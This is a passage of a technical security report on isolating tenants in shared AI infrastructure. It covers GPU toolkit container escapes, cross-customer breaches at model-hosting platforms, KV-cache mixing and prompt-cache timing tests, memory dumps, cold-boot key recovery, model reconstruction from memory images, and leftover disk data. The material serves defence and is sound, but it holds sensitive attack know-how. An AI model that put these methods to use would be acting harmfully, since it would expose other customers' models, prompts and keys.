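In the second flaw, CVE-2025-23266, a hook inherited settings that the image's author had written, including one that can make a program load extra code. The hook then ran the author's code as root on the host. Wiz, the security company that found the flaw, warns in *NVIDIAScape* that a malicious customer of a shared GPU service could use it to steal or alter the models of everyone else on the same hardware. Both flaws scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity. The US agency CISA noted no known exploitation of the second flaw in the days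 after its publication (GCVE vulnerability record, 2025).

| Flaw | Affected versions | Exposed settings | Fixed versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | Toolkit up to 1.16.1; GPU Operator up to 24.6.1 | Default settings, but not CDI mode | Toolkit 1.16.2; GPU Operator 24.6.2 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | Toolkit up to 1.17.7; GPU Operator up to 25.3.0 | CDI mode; from Toolkit 1.17.5, other modes too | Toolkit 1.17.8; GPU Operator 25.3.1 |

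The GPU Operator installs the toolkit across a Kubernetes cluster. The Container Device Interface (CDI) is a standard way to describe the devices a container should receive. Operators who used CDI were safe from the first flaw, but in older versions the second flaw affected only them.

NVIDIA's February 2025 fix for a related flaw, CVE-2025-23359, may have led to CVE-2025-23266. According to GCVE, the toolkit then stopped putting certain compatibility libraries from the image where programs look for them by default. The hook behind CVE-2025-23266 enables the same kind of library, and NVIDIA seems to have used it to restore a convenience the fix had removed.

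The container runtime, which starts containers, can have similar flaws. In June 2026 Google disclosed five flaws in containerd, the runtime on its Kubernetes nodes. One let a label in an image run a command on the host, and another let an attacker attach host folders and devices to a restored container. Attackers needed permission to create pods. gVisor did not protect the host from these two because, Google Cloud notes, containerd processes the labels and devices before the sandbox starts. Putting each container in a small virtual machine would probably not protect the host either if containerd still ran on a host that tenants share.

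### When a customer uploads a program

A platform that hosts customers' models often has to run their code. Many model files use Python's pickle format, which stores instructions for rebuilding objects, and loading the file runs those instructions. Other platforms accept entire containers. The uploaded code runs on a worker, which needs credentials to fetch models and store results. If those credentials also cover other customers' files, an attacker may be able to reach those files without escaping the container.

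In 2024 Wiz reported this kind of failure at three platforms. Palo Alto Networks found two related problems in Google's Vertex AI.

| Platform | First foothold | Boundary crossed | Data within reach | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | A pickle model that ran code when loaded | From a pod to the wider cluster, using the node's credentials | Other customers' private models | Stopped pods from requesting the node's credentials |
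| Replicate | A model packaged as a container | From the container to a work queue that customers shared | Other customers' prompts and results, which an attacker could also alter | Encrypted internal traffic and reduced containers' network privileges |
| SAP AI Core | An ordinary training job | Past the network rules to internal services that required no password | Customers' files and cloud credentials, and control of the cluster | Fixed the reported flaws |
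| Vertex AI, training | A custom training job | From the job to the rest of the customer's project | All the project's storage and database tables | Fixed the reported flaw |
| Vertex AI, serving | A model with an altered container image | From one deployed model to others in the same project | Other models and fine-tuned adapters | Fixed the reported flaw |

Palo Alto Networks' *ModeLeak* shows that if someone in an organisation deploys a poisoned model from a public repository, that model can copy the organisation's other models. The researchers tested this inside their company's own project and copied only their own models, so they did not show one customer stealing from another.

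The account that served models had mostly read-only access, which was enough to copy them. Google's console did not let users export a fine-tuned language model, but the account could read the storage bucket that held the model's adapter, the extra weights that fine-tuning adds.

Adapters are small enough to steal quickly. A common kind stores the changes to a large matrix as two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, an adapter of rank 16 has 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the original. At that ratio, an adapter for a model with seven billion parameters takes up about 110 MB at two bytes per number. Stealing it would take about 40 minutes under the cap on outgoing traffic in the earlier example, where stealing 1 TB of weights took 250 days.

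In September 2026 Google disclosed a control plane flaw in which a missing permission check let an attacker register a cluster in another customer's project and then impersonate some of that customer's service accounts. The attacker would have needed to know the project's number and the name of a suitable account. Google found no exploitation and repaired its servers, so customers had nothing to install. Narrow credentials would have limited the damage from such an attack, but the provider's systems still have to issue them correctly.

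### Many customers inside one process

Customers of a shared model endpoint don't normally upload code, but only the serving engine's bookkeeping keeps their data separate. In *copy.fail*, the blogger obormot compares the page cache involved in Copy Fail with a KV cache that has no separate space for each tenant.

An accelerator has to read the model's weights to produce each new token. Engines such as vLLM, a widely used open-source program, process many users' requests in one batch so that they share each read. In most steps, each request occupies its own rows of a matrix, and the rows don't affect one another. The attention step also looks up the earlier conversation, which the engine stores in blocks of KV cache. A block table lists each request's blocks.

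Suppose Alice's conversation is in blocks 3 and 8 and Bob's is in blocks 5 and 6. If a fault puts blocks 3 and 8 in Bob's entry, the model answers Bob from Alice's conversation. The GPU detects no error because one process owns all four blocks.

In *Here is a GIFT*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) produced this failure deliberately. They used CVE-2025-24357, which let a malicious model file run code in older versions of vLLM, to make every request use the first request's blocks. When two test users introduced themselves as Alice and Bob, both received a reply that greeted Alice.

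Such a leak can also happen without an attacker. In March 2023, a caching bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations, and OpenAI took the service offline to fix it. Serving engines also change quickly, and each change can introduce a bug. Shi and colleagues counted 7,500 changes to vLLM's code in one year and 31 published vulnerabilities.

A server can keep one copy of the base model and apply each customer's adapter to that customer's rows in the batch. A mistake would send one customer's request through another's tuned model. Cached values also depend on the adapter, so the engine has to record which adapter produced each cached block.

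### Timing tests on shared prompts

If an engine reuses the KV cache when prompts share a prefix, such as a company's standing instructions, a customer can measure the time saved. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so a prefix of 2,000 tokens takes about 2 × 70 billion × 2,000 = 280 trillion operations. Eight accelerators that together sustain 3,200 trillion operations per second need about 88 milliseconds to process it. Most of that delay disappears if the prefix is already in the cache.

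A Stanford group used this difference in 2025 to audit 17 commercial services. One account sent a long random prompt, and a second account then sent a prompt with the same beginning. For comparison, the second account also sent entirely new prompts. The researchers repeated this many times and tested whether the two sets of response times differed by more than chance would explain. Seven providers shared cached prefixes between customers, and several changed their systems after the researchers told them.

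An audit is easier than an attack because the auditor knows what the first account sent, while an attacker must guess. Each guess also enters the cache, so a second try at the same text will be fast even if the guess was wrong. The attacker must therefore get the answer from one measurement or wait for the engine to discard the entry.

The size of the cached unit also affects how hard a prompt is to guess. Some engines match prefixes token by token, which lets an attacker extend a guess one token at a time. vLLM normally reuses only whole blocks, often of 16 tokens, so the attacker has to guess an entire block correctly. This makes free text very hard to recover, but it doesn't protect a form with well-known wording. If a clinic's prompt is fixed except for one of 1,000 diagnoses, the attacker needs at most 1,000 guesses.

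Separating the cache by customer prevents one customer from running this test on another. vLLM supports this with a secret value that the operator mixes into the cache's lookup key. However, customers who use the same prefix then each need their own copy of its cache. In a typical 70-billion-parameter model, the KV cache takes about 0.33 MB per token, or 0.66 GB for the 2,000-token prefix. If 100 customers use that prefix at once, their copies take up 66 GB, most of one 80 GB accelerator. An operator could share the cache for public instructions and separate the rest, since a cache hit on text that everyone can read reveals little.

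### Tracking each user's data on the GPU

Shi and colleagues propose GIFT, which checks the engine's bookkeeping from outside. A small program called the monitor runs in its own virtual machine and has sole control of the GPUs. The engine still schedules the work but handles only encrypted text.

1. The user's device splits the prompt into tokens and encrypts them with a key that only the user and the monitor have.
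2. The engine batches the encrypted tokens and asks the monitor to run a GPU program on them.
3. The monitor keeps a record of who owns each segment of GPU memory. It refuses to run the program if the operation would mix two users' data.
4. If the operation passes, the monitor decrypts the tokens, runs the program and records the owner of each result.
5. The monitor encrypts each new token with its owner's key before returning it to the engine.

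In the Alice and Bob attack, the monitor would find Bob's request paired with Alice's blocks and reject it.

In earlier research, tracking ownership at every instruction made GPU programs 2.5 to 5.7 times slower. GIFT is faster because the researchers worked out each program's data flows in advance. For one simple operation on a batch of B requests, with H numbers per request, tracking every instruction takes 7 × B × H steps, while GIFT takes 2 × B + 1. With 64 requests and 5,120 numbers each, GIFT takes 129 steps instead of about 2.3 million. The CPU runs these steps while the GPU is busy with earlier work.

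GIFT reduced throughput by up to 4.1% with vLLM and 2.3% with DistServe, another engine. A second version, GIFT-CC, uses confidential computing so that users don't have to trust the host's operating system or hypervisor. It reduced throughput by up to 6.7% in ordinary use and 10.7% with speculative decoding, in which a quick method drafts tokens for the main model to check. NVIDIA's encrypted link between processor and GPU caused most of the 10.7% loss. The researchers had only one GPU that supported confidential computing, so they could not test GIFT-CC on their largest models.

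The basic version trusts the host and its hypervisor, so a guest-to-host escape such as Januscape could defeat it. Both versions trust NVIDIA's driver software. Shi and colleagues point out that CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming GPUs, has had no published vulnerabilities in a decade. This is only mildly reassuring, because GPUBreach took over a host through flaws in NVIDIA's driver.

The rules also take work to maintain. People wrote the data-flow descriptions by hand, then used a tool to check them against the code. The library covers 29 families of GPU programs, and an engine that adds a new kind of program needs a new rule. If the source code is secret, the operator has to infer the rule from tests, which may miss a data flow.

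GIFT's encryption adds a random number to each token, so an engine couldn't detect that two customers had sent the same prefix. This would probably prevent the Stanford test from working, although GIFT doesn't claim to stop timing leaks. The saving from shared prefixes would be lost because the engine couldn't match them.

### Choosing among the remedies

Running each container in its own small virtual machine gives the best protection against kernel flaws. Im lists Kata Containers, which works this way, as effective against Copy Fail. If the virtual machine also has its own GPU and runs NVIDIA's toolkit inside it, a toolkit flaw exposes only that customer's virtual machine. Hypervisor flaws are still a risk, and a whole GPU costs more than a share of one. gVisor is lighter, but it passes GPU commands to the host's driver, so an attacker in the container may still be able to exploit flaws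 in that driver.

Virtual machines would not have fixed the credential problem at Vertex AI, because the account that read the other models had permission to read them. A platform can instead give each worker a credential that expires within minutes and covers only the model that worker is serving. This needs careful engineering but almost no GPU time. For a platform that runs strangers' code, it is probably the best first step after patching.

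Network rules can block a worker from reaching services it doesn't need. They would have blocked the route to the node's credentials at Hugging Face. SAP had such rules, but they exempted one user identity that a customer's job could assume. A platform should therefore enforce the rules outside the container, where the customer's code can't exempt itself from them.

Safe model formats such as safetensors store numbers and a description of their layout, with no code to run. They take little effort to adopt and would have removed the first foothold at Hugging Face, but they would not have helped in the other four cases, where the platform accepted customers' code or containers by design.

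A provider that serves only its own models can avoid most of these problems by not accepting code. It still has to separate cached prefixes and keep the engine's records correct. GIFT's overhead of a few percent looks reasonable for medical or legal prompts, but it is a research system and requires changes on users' devices. A customer who can't wait for something like it can pay for a dedicated endpoint, where a mistake in the block table would mix up only that customer's own requests.

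## Memory dumps: how running data is copied out

A memory dump is a copy of a computer's memory at one moment, usually saved as a file. Engineers use dumps to find out why a program or machine crashed, and hypervisors make similar copies to pause, back up or move virtual machines. Disk encryption doesn't keep secrets out of these copies, because a running host's memory can hold both the disk's data key and the decrypted weights. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* lists "an errant crash dump" alongside provider bugs and malicious insiders as a way such data can leak, often without anyone noticing.

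A dump also turns short-lived data into a lasting file, which is often less protected than the original memory. The file may stay for months on a debugging server or in a vendor's support system, where engineers who aren't allowed to log in to the host can open it.

### Nine ways to copy memory

| Path | Who can start it | Where the copy goes | What it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process core dump | Anyone who can crash the program; its own user or an administrator | A file on the host, or a crash-collection service | One program's main memory |
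| Kernel crash dump | An administrator; anyone who can crash the kernel | Local disk or a dump server | The machine's main memory, sometimes filtered |
| Virtual-machine snapshot | The provider; the customer, if the provider offers it | The host's disk or shared storage | The guest's main memory; GPU memory too with some virtual GPUs |
| Suspend file | The guest's administrator or the provider | The guest's disk or the host's | The guest's main memory; GPU memory if the driver saves it |
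| Live-migration stream | The provider's control plane | Across the network to another host | The guest's main memory; GPU memory too with some virtual GPUs |
| Inspection by the hypervisor | Whoever controls the host | Anywhere | The guest's main memory directly; GPU memory indirectly |
| GPU core dump | The program's user; a GPU fault, if dumps are on | A file named in the program's settings | Accelerator memory, often with a main-memory dump beside it |
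| Device access to memory | Whoever controls a device or its firmware | The device, then perhaps the network | Main memory the device can reach; sometimes GPU memory |
| Physical capture | Someone standing at the server | The attacker's own computer | Main memory |

When a Linux program crashes, the kernel can save the program's memory to a file or pass it to a crash handler. By default, the dump leaves out files that the program had mapped into memory, so it would omit a model file loaded that way but include weights that the program had copied into ordinary memory. If the program runs in a container, the host's settings determine which handler receives the dump, so a crash in a customer's container can leave a copy of the program's memory on the host, where the customer can't delete it.

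In 2025 the security company Qualys showed that an ordinary user could exploit flaws in two common Linux crash handlers to read the memory dump of a privileged program. Qualys used one of these flaws to obtain password hashes.

The host's kernel treats a guest's memory as part of the virtual machine monitor's memory. A core dump of QEMU, one such monitor, can therefore contain all of the guest's memory unless the operator has configured QEMU to leave it out.

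Linux uses a second, small kernel to make a kernel crash dump, because the failed kernel can't reliably write a file. The second kernel is kept in reserved memory and starts after the crash to save the first kernel's memory. Without filtering, the dump includes the memory of every guest on the host. The public attack code for Januscape, which only crashes hosts, could therefore put other customers' data on a provider's dump server. The attacker would still need a way to read that server.

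Many cloud snapshots cover only disks, but a snapshot of a running virtual machine can include its memory. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) suggests using ordinary forensic tools to find a model's weights in such a snapshot. A suspend file contains much the same data, whether the guest or the hypervisor writes it. NVIDIA's Linux driver can also save GPU memory to a temporary file before a machine suspends, creating a second file to protect.

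Live migration sends the same data over a network. If the operator hasn't turned on encryption for the stream, anyone who can intercept it can read the guest's memory and may be able to change it. In 2008, researchers at the University of Michigan altered a login program inside a virtual machine during migration. Encryption doesn't help if an attacker can choose the destination, because the receiving host gets a working copy.

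An attacker who controls the hypervisor needs none of these features and can read an ordinary guest's memory without pausing the guest or creating a file. GPU memory is harder to read when the GPU is passed through to the guest, but the attacker could read it through the memory window that the GPU exposes over PCIe, or alter the guest's software to copy the data out.

GPU core dumps are off by default in NVIDIA's software. If a developer turns them on and a GPU program fails, the dump can include the GPU's main memory. The software then normally aborts the program, which can also produce a process core dump, so one fault may copy a running model's data from both GPU memory and host memory.

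The GPU dump can also contain conversations that have ended, because a serving engine usually reserves memory for the KV cache once and reuses its blocks without clearing them. At the 0.33 MB per token used earlier, a cache that fills half the memory of eight 80 GB accelerators holds about 970,000 tokens. In common model designs, the first layer's cached values depend only on the token and its position. Someone who also has the weights can compute these values for every token in the vocabulary and use them to look up each token of the conversation in turn.

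An attacker can also copy main memory through a device, either by modifying a card's firmware or by plugging in their own device. The IOMMU limits which memory the device can reach, but it doesn't protect the data the device legitimately handles. For a network card, that data includes the contents of GPU memory that a cluster exchanges over RDMA.

### Cold memory

Physical capture works because the charge that stores each bit in a memory chip takes time to leak away after the power is cut. Halderman, Schoen and colleagues (2008), in *Lest We Remember*, measured how long this takes in six computers made between 1999 and 2007. At normal temperatures, the memory took between about 2.5 and 35 seconds to lose everything, depending on the computer.

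Cooling slows the leak. The researchers sprayed the chips with an upside-down can of compressed-air duster, which brought them to −50 °C. Typically, fewer than 1% of the bits had changed after ten minutes without power. One module kept in liquid nitrogen had lost 0.17% of its bits after an hour.

An attacker can then restart the computer with a small program that copies memory to a drive or over a network. Cutting the power first prevents the operating system from erasing anything. Many servers with error-correcting memory clear it when they start, but an attacker can move the cooled modules into a machine that doesn't. The researchers copied 1 GB in about 30 seconds. At that rate, copying 2 TB from a server would take more than 16 hours, but the attacker has time because the data stops decaying once the new machine starts refreshing the chips.

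In 2008, Halderman and colleagues found that newer memory chips lost their data faster after power was cut. Later memory controllers also scramble the data they store, though in 2017 a University of Michigan team recovered an encryption key from scrambled DDR4 memory. An accelerator's HBM is in the same package as the GPU, so a thief can't unplug it like an ordinary memory module. For a cloud host, cold-boot attacks are a smaller worry than other ways of copying memory, since they require someone at the rack and can reach only one server at a time. But the 2008 study's methods for finding keys work on every kind of memory image.

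### How to recognise a key

A 32-byte key looks like any other 32 random bytes. AES, the standard cipher for disks and network connections, makes the key easier to find by expanding it into a longer key schedule, which is 176 bytes for a 16-byte key and 240 bytes for a 32-byte key. Programs usually keep the schedule in memory to avoid recomputing it for each block of data.

Fixed rules determine each later part of the schedule from earlier parts. Most steps use XOR, which compares two strings of bits and writes a 1 wherever they differ, so 1010 and 0110 give 1100. A search program can test whether the bytes starting at each position in the image follow these rules. For a 16-byte key, the first 16 bytes of the schedule determine the other 160, so random data has a 1 in 2^1,280 chance of passing the test.

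The same structure can also be used to correct errors. If a tenth of the ones in a 32-byte key have decayed to zeros, searching all keys with that many errors would require testing more than 2^56 candidates, about 72 quadrillion. Halderman and colleagues instead checked parts of the key schedule against each other. They rebuilt 16-byte keys with 15% errors in a fraction of a second, and about half of those with 30% errors within 30 seconds.

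Their program found the keys of several disk encryption products, including Microsoft's BitLocker, Apple's FileVault and Linux's dm-crypt. On a laptop with 2 GB of memory, an automated attack on BitLocker took about 25 minutes from cutting the power to opening the disk. Another product, Loop-AES, used 65 keys per disk and stored an inverted copy of each key schedule to avoid leaving long-term traces in the memory chips, but the extra copies made its keys easier to identify.

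Private keys for web servers have another kind of structure, because most software stores them in a standard format with labelled fields. The researchers searched the memory of a computer running the Apache web server for the start of that format and found several copies of the server's key, with no false matches. Access tokens, many of which begin with a fixed prefix, can be even easier to find, and prompts are ordinary text.

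### How to recognise a model

Weights don't follow a checkable rule as a key schedule does, but the software that runs a model keeps detailed records of their layout. A safetensors file starts with a list of the name, shape and position of each tensor (an array of the model's numbers). If the host has cached the file, the image will include that list. Other information about the layout remains after the model is loaded. *DeepSteal* (2021) describes how PyTorch, a widely used framework, keeps a packed copy of each layer in main memory when a model runs on the processor. The layout is so regular that a byte's position in memory gives its place in the original matrix.

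GPU memory is harder to interpret by itself, because weights lie end to end with nothing to mark where each tensor starts. Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychiatry*, solved this with a forensic tool called AiP, which uses images of both memories:

1. It finds the object in main memory that represents the whole model.
2. It follows that object's links to the record of each layer and tensor.
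3. It discards damaged records and those with the wrong name or shape.
4. It locates each tensor's numbers in main or GPU memory and loads the rebuilt model into a new program.

For example, if a record describes a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers at two bytes each, the tool reads about 33.6 MB from the address in the record. AiP recovered all 30 test models exactly. The largest had about 94 million parameters, less than a ten-thousandth the size of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier examples.

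A model can also depend on custom code. Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Zen*, extended the method to recover that code from memory and applied it to 21 types of model, including Llama 3. In one test on a drone's vision system, the tool found 59,054 functions in memory and identified the 342 that belonged to the model. It then matched the model to the public one its developers had started from. Encrypting the model file made no difference, because the program had to decrypt it to run.

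These results assume a complete image, a common framework and no hardware encryption of memory. To steal a model spread over 13 accelerators, a thief would also have to gather images from at least two servers and fit the pieces together. That would take a lot of work, but the same records describe how the software divided the model.

Even a partial or damaged copy can be useful. Lin and colleagues identified the public model family behind a fine-tuned variant by computing simple statistics for each layer in weights dumped from a GPU, such as the average and the share of zeros. Similarity scores within a family were above 0.99. *DeepFreeze* (2021) recovered a model from a cold-boot image of a small AI device, with errors in the weights. Because an error can make a weight infinite and stop the model from working, the method treats any weight outside −5 to +5 as wrong.

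### Storm-0558 and the missing dump

In May and June 2023, hackers whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. Investigators linked the group to the Chinese government. The group had a key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens for consumer accounts, so it could forge tokens. A separate flaw led Microsoft's business email service to accept the forged tokens too.

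That September, Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) said that a signing system had crashed in April 2021 and that a timing fault had left the key in the crash dump, which should have omitted it. Staff then moved the dump from an isolated network to a debugging environment on the company's ordinary network, and scanners failed to detect the key. The hackers later took over the account of an engineer with access to that environment. Microsoft no longer had logs that could show the theft, but called this the most probable route.

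In March 2024 Microsoft corrected the account, saying it had not found any crash dump containing the key. The timing fault would have affected whether a dump could leave the secure environment, not whether the dump contained the key. The original post had presented moving dumps out as standard practice, but Microsoft now said only that its rules had not prohibited it. It kept the broader theory that operational errors had let the key leave the secure environment and that the hackers had found it in the debugging environment.

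The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. Microsoft had examined 46 hypotheses, ranging from an insider to a quantum computer. Microsoft told the board in November 2023 that its September post was inaccurate, but did not correct it for another four months. The board objected that customers had meanwhile been judging their own risk in the belief that Microsoft had found the cause.

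The case is therefore evidence that poor dump handling can hamper an investigation, but it doesn't prove that anyone has stolen a signing key from a crash dump. Microsoft thought a leak through a dump was technically possible, had not banned moving dumps and had not kept the logs needed to test this. It has since prohibited taking such material out of production, and it acknowledges that its scanners for leaked credentials have limits.

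Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, a month before the supposed crash, but delayed its removal and later stopped replacing such keys after an outage. If Microsoft had retired the key on time, the hackers could not have used it in 2023, however they obtained it.

### Controlling dumps

Most dump controls protect against people who obtain the file later, but do little against an attacker who already controls the host and can read memory directly. Confidential virtual machines defend against that attacker because the hypervisor can copy their memory only in encrypted form.

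Turning dumps off is the simplest control, and it should be the default for GPU core dumps on production hosts. Filtering dumps instead keeps some of their diagnostic value. Linux's usual tool for kernel dumps can omit free pages and pages belonging to programs, which removes most guest memory. But the kernel's own memory stays in the file, including the key of any disk that dm-crypt has opened, so someone with a filtered dump can still use it to unlock the host's disk.

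Programs can also mark pages that contain secrets so that Linux leaves them out of a process core dump. This works only if the program marks every copy, including any that a library may have made in a temporary buffer. A hypervisor's snapshot still includes the marked pages. A newer Linux feature hides chosen pages even from most of the kernel, but the machine can't hibernate while a program is using it.

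An operator can let a host write dumps that it can't read by giving it only the public half of a key pair. The host encrypts the dump with a fresh data key, encrypts that key with the public key and erases the unencrypted copy. Only the holder of the private key, which is kept on another system, can decrypt the dump. The FreeBSD operating system has offered this for kernel dumps since 2018. The host has to encrypt the data as it writes, because data from a temporary plaintext file could remain on the disk after the file is deleted. This method doesn't suit suspend files, which the host must be able to read to resume the guest. For those files, Halderman and colleagues recommend requiring a secret from outside the machine.

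The longer a provider keeps memory dumps, the more of them a thief can find. If 1,000 hosts each produce two dumps a year and the provider keeps them for 90 days, about 490 are in storage at any time. Keeping them for seven days reduces this to about 38. A log of who created, moved or opened each dump contains few secrets, and the provider should keep it for years on another system.

Memory snapshots are deliberate, so a provider can require a second person to approve them. Manual approval is impractical for live migration, which may happen automatically thousands of times a day. The provider can instead restrict which hosts may receive a guest and authenticate those hosts before sending it.

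Clearing memory when a program releases it keeps old secrets out of later dumps. Halderman and colleagues cite research showing that this need not add much overhead, but clearing released memory can't remove a key that is still in use. It also misses memory that a program keeps allocated, so a serving engine would have to clear its own KV cache blocks, just as GPU firmware has to clear local memory between tenants.

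### What engineers would lose

Without dumps, some faults become very hard to diagnose. A bug that affects one host in a thousand once a month may never appear in testing. Removing dumps can also harm security, because a failed guest-to-host escape often crashes the host. An operator with no record of the kernel's state might blame a bad memory module and restart the machine, giving the attacker another try.

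For most crashes, engineers need only the registers, the sequence of function calls and some of the kernel's records, which fit in a few megabytes. A provider can collect that much from every crash and encrypt it. If the fault keeps returning, engineers can try to reproduce it on a host with random weights and invented prompts, where a full dump reveals nothing valuable. Full dumps of a customer's machine should then be rare enough that the provider can ask the customer first.

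| Path | How to prevent the copy | How to protect the copy | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process core dump | Turn it off, or leave out marked pages | Encrypt to an outside key; delete within days; log access | Secrets copied to unmarked pages |
| Kernel crash dump | Filter out programs' and guests' pages | Encrypt to an outside key; delete within days; log access | Disk keys and network data in the kernel |
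| Virtual-machine snapshot | Disable memory snapshots, or require a second approver | Encrypt; delete after use; log every restore | The full guest, to anyone allowed to restore it |
| Suspend file | Shut the guest down instead | Require an outside secret to resume | The full guest once someone supplies the secret |
| Live-migration stream | Keep the guest on one host | Encrypt; verify the receiving host | The guest's memory on the new host |
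| Inspection by the hypervisor | Use a confidential virtual machine | None once the attacker has the plaintext | Everything in an ordinary guest |
| GPU core dump | Leave it off, or omit the GPU's main memory | Encrypt to an outside key; delete within days; log access | Fragments in registers and local memory |
| Device access to memory | Turn on the IOMMU; accept only signed firmware | None once the device has the plaintext | Pages opened to the device |
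| Physical capture | Lock racks and cases; encrypt memory in the processor | None once the attacker has the plaintext | Keys in ordinary memory for seconds, or minutes if cooled |

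## Raw disk reads: weights and prompts left in storage

Unlike main memory, a disk keeps its data after the power goes off, until something overwrites it. Deleting a file usually removes only the record of where the file was. Someone who can read the disk directly, block by block, may therefore recover deleted weights and prompts, along with files that the operating system does not permit them to open.

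### From a file to a flash chip

When a program opens a file by name, the guest's filesystem looks up the name, checks whether the program's user may read the file, and finds which numbered blocks of a virtual volume hold its contents. The volume looks like one drive to the guest, but in a cloud it is often provided by a storage cluster that the host reaches over a network. The cluster splits the volume into chunks and keeps copies of each chunk on several drives. Each drive's firmware maps the data to flash cells and occasionally moves it to spread the wear.

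Suppose a model file starts at block 2,000,000 of a volume, and the cluster uses chunks of 1,024 blocks. Dividing 2,000,000 by 1,024 gives 1,953, with a remainder of 128.

| Layer | Where the file begins | Who can read it there |
|---|---|---|
| File | The file's name | Users whom the file permissions allow |
| Virtual volume | Block 2,000,000 | The guest's administrator; anyone who attaches the volume or a copy |
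| Storage cluster | Chunk 1,953, block 128, on three drives | The provider's storage software and staff |
| Physical drive | A flash page that the firmware picks | Whoever controls the machine the drive is plugged into |

File permissions are a few bytes that the filesystem stores with the file, and only the guest's operating system enforces them. The storage layers below it receive requests for numbered blocks, such as block 2,000,000, with no file name or user, so they can check only whether the machine making the request may use the volume.

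### What ends up on disk

Operators deliberately store some of this data, including weight files and their local copies, logs of prompts and answers, and training checkpoints. A training run usually keeps several checkpoints, each about 14 TB in the earlier trillion-parameter example.

Copies in swap, snapshots and backups are easier to forget. Swap is disk space that holds pages moved out of memory, so it can contain prompts and keys that no program ever saved to a file. Snapshots and backups copy everything on the volume, including deleted files that haven't been overwritten yet.

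A service that logs a million exchanges a day, each with a 12 kB prompt and a 4 kB reply, writes 16 GB of logs a day. A 20 GB fragment of an old log disk would hold 1.25 million exchanges, but 20 GB of a 1 TB weight file is only 2% of the model. Leftover storage therefore tends to be a greater risk to users' text than to large models, although small adapters fit easily in a fragment of that size.

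An attacker can reach stored blocks by four routes:

| Route | Access needed | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks reused without clearing | An ordinary paid account | Fragments from previous customers, whom the attacker can't choose |
| A copied or shared snapshot | Permission to share the victim's snapshots; none if the victim made one public | The whole volume at one moment |
| A volume attached to another machine | Permission to attach the victim's volumes, or the provider's operations privilege | The whole volume, with the attacker as administrator |
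| A removed or returned drive | The drive itself | A whole local disk, or scattered chunks of many volumes |

### Dirty disks

Context Information Security, a British security company, found the first of these problems while testing rented servers. One brand-new server contained traces of a WordPress site and a database that nobody had installed. The testers suspected a badly prepared system image, but a second new server held different data, including part of a website's customer database and logs that identified another machine. In *Assessing Cloud Node Security* (2011), the company reported extracting usernames, passwords and database contents from other customers' disks. It did not name the providers, but Computer Weekly's *Investigation reveals serious cloud computing data security flaws* later identified the two affected as Rackspace and VPS.net. Context had also tested Amazon EC2 and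 Gigenet.

When the affected providers created a server, they assigned it a section of disk and wrote the operating system over the beginning. The rest still held any data the previous customer had left. On Rackspace's older platform, guests read the physical disk directly, so a guest's administrator could see the old data by reading the unused part of the disk. Some of that data was less than a week old. The fragments were scattered at random, so an attacker could not target a particular customer.

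Rackspace already wrote zeros over disk space when a customer gave it up, but the process missed some data. Fixing the process protected new servers but didn't remove old fragments from the disks of thousands of running ones. Rackspace had to clean those disks or move the customers to a newer platform, where a guest can't read a block until it has written to it. The work lasted from March 2011 until early 2012. Rackspace knew of no one who had exploited the flaw.

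VPS.net said it had deployed a fix in 15 days. Its software came from OnApp, which supplied more than 250 other providers. OnApp made wiping optional because wiping every disk would have created too much traffic on the disks.

DigitalOcean, a US provider, fixed the same problem in 2013 and then reintroduced it. In April it announced in *Resolved LVM Data Issue* (2013) that all new servers came with a blank disk. It began wiping disks whenever customers deleted servers, but as the company grew, the wiping slowed other customers' work. DigitalOcean then made wiping optional and off by default, without emailing the customers whose programs created and deleted servers automatically. According to Apache Libcloud's *Security updates and reports*, versions 0.12.3 to 0.13.3 of Libcloud, a library for managing servers at many providers, did not request the wipe, so later customers could read data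 that Libcloud's users had left on the disks.

Providers can be tempted to skip wiping disks because a short rental brings in little money for the drive time a wipe takes. eWEEK reported that DigitalOcean's cheapest server cost $5 a month and came with a 20 GB drive. A customer who used it for an hour would have paid less than a cent, but wiping 20 GB would keep a drive fully busy for 40 seconds, assuming it writes 500 MB per second.

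When users complained in December, DigitalOcean's first response, *Transparency Regarding Data Security*, denied that data had leaked between accounts and argued that data on a disk the customer had not wiped "should be considered not sensitive". This was a poor argument because many customers did not know the default had changed. The Brooks Review's *So You Thought DigitalOcean Was Great?* (2013) said people were pulling web server logs from other users' accounts. Two days later DigitalOcean called the change a mistake, restored wiping for every deletion, and added a layer that returns zeros for any block the new customer has not written.

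Returning zeros when a customer reads disk space they haven't written to is more reliable than wiping the space, because it protects the next customer even if a wipe fails or a program doesn't request one. But the old data stays on the drive, where the provider's staff or a thief might still read it, so the provider also needs to wipe or encrypt the drive.

### How large providers clear storage now

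The large clouds combine these methods. AWS says it wipes network volumes immediately before reuse. On its current machines, local NVMe drives (fast flash drives inside the server) encrypt everything with keys unique to each drive, and AWS destroys the keys when the customer stops or terminates the machine. Google says it encrypts volumes by default and discards the keys when a customer deletes a volume. Microsoft says a customer who reads a part of an Azure disk they have never written to gets zeros.

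A customer can repeat Context's test by reading a new volume before using it. If the volume returns only zeros, the customer can't see old data through it, but the provider's drives may still hold some. The test is most useful at smaller GPU clouds and on bare metal, where the customer may get the same local drives that the last tenant used for a model cache.

### Snapshots that leave the account

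An attacker with stolen cloud credentials can use snapshots to copy a chosen victim's volume. They take a snapshot of the volume, share it with their own account and build a new volume from it, while the victim's machine keeps running. Datadog Security Labs' *Stealing an EBS snapshot by creating a snapshot and sharing it* describes the method for EBS, Amazon's network volumes, and cites the Russian military intelligence hack of the Democratic National Committee in 2016 as a real case. A cap on the host's outgoing traffic would not slow this theft, because the data moves inside the provider's storage system.

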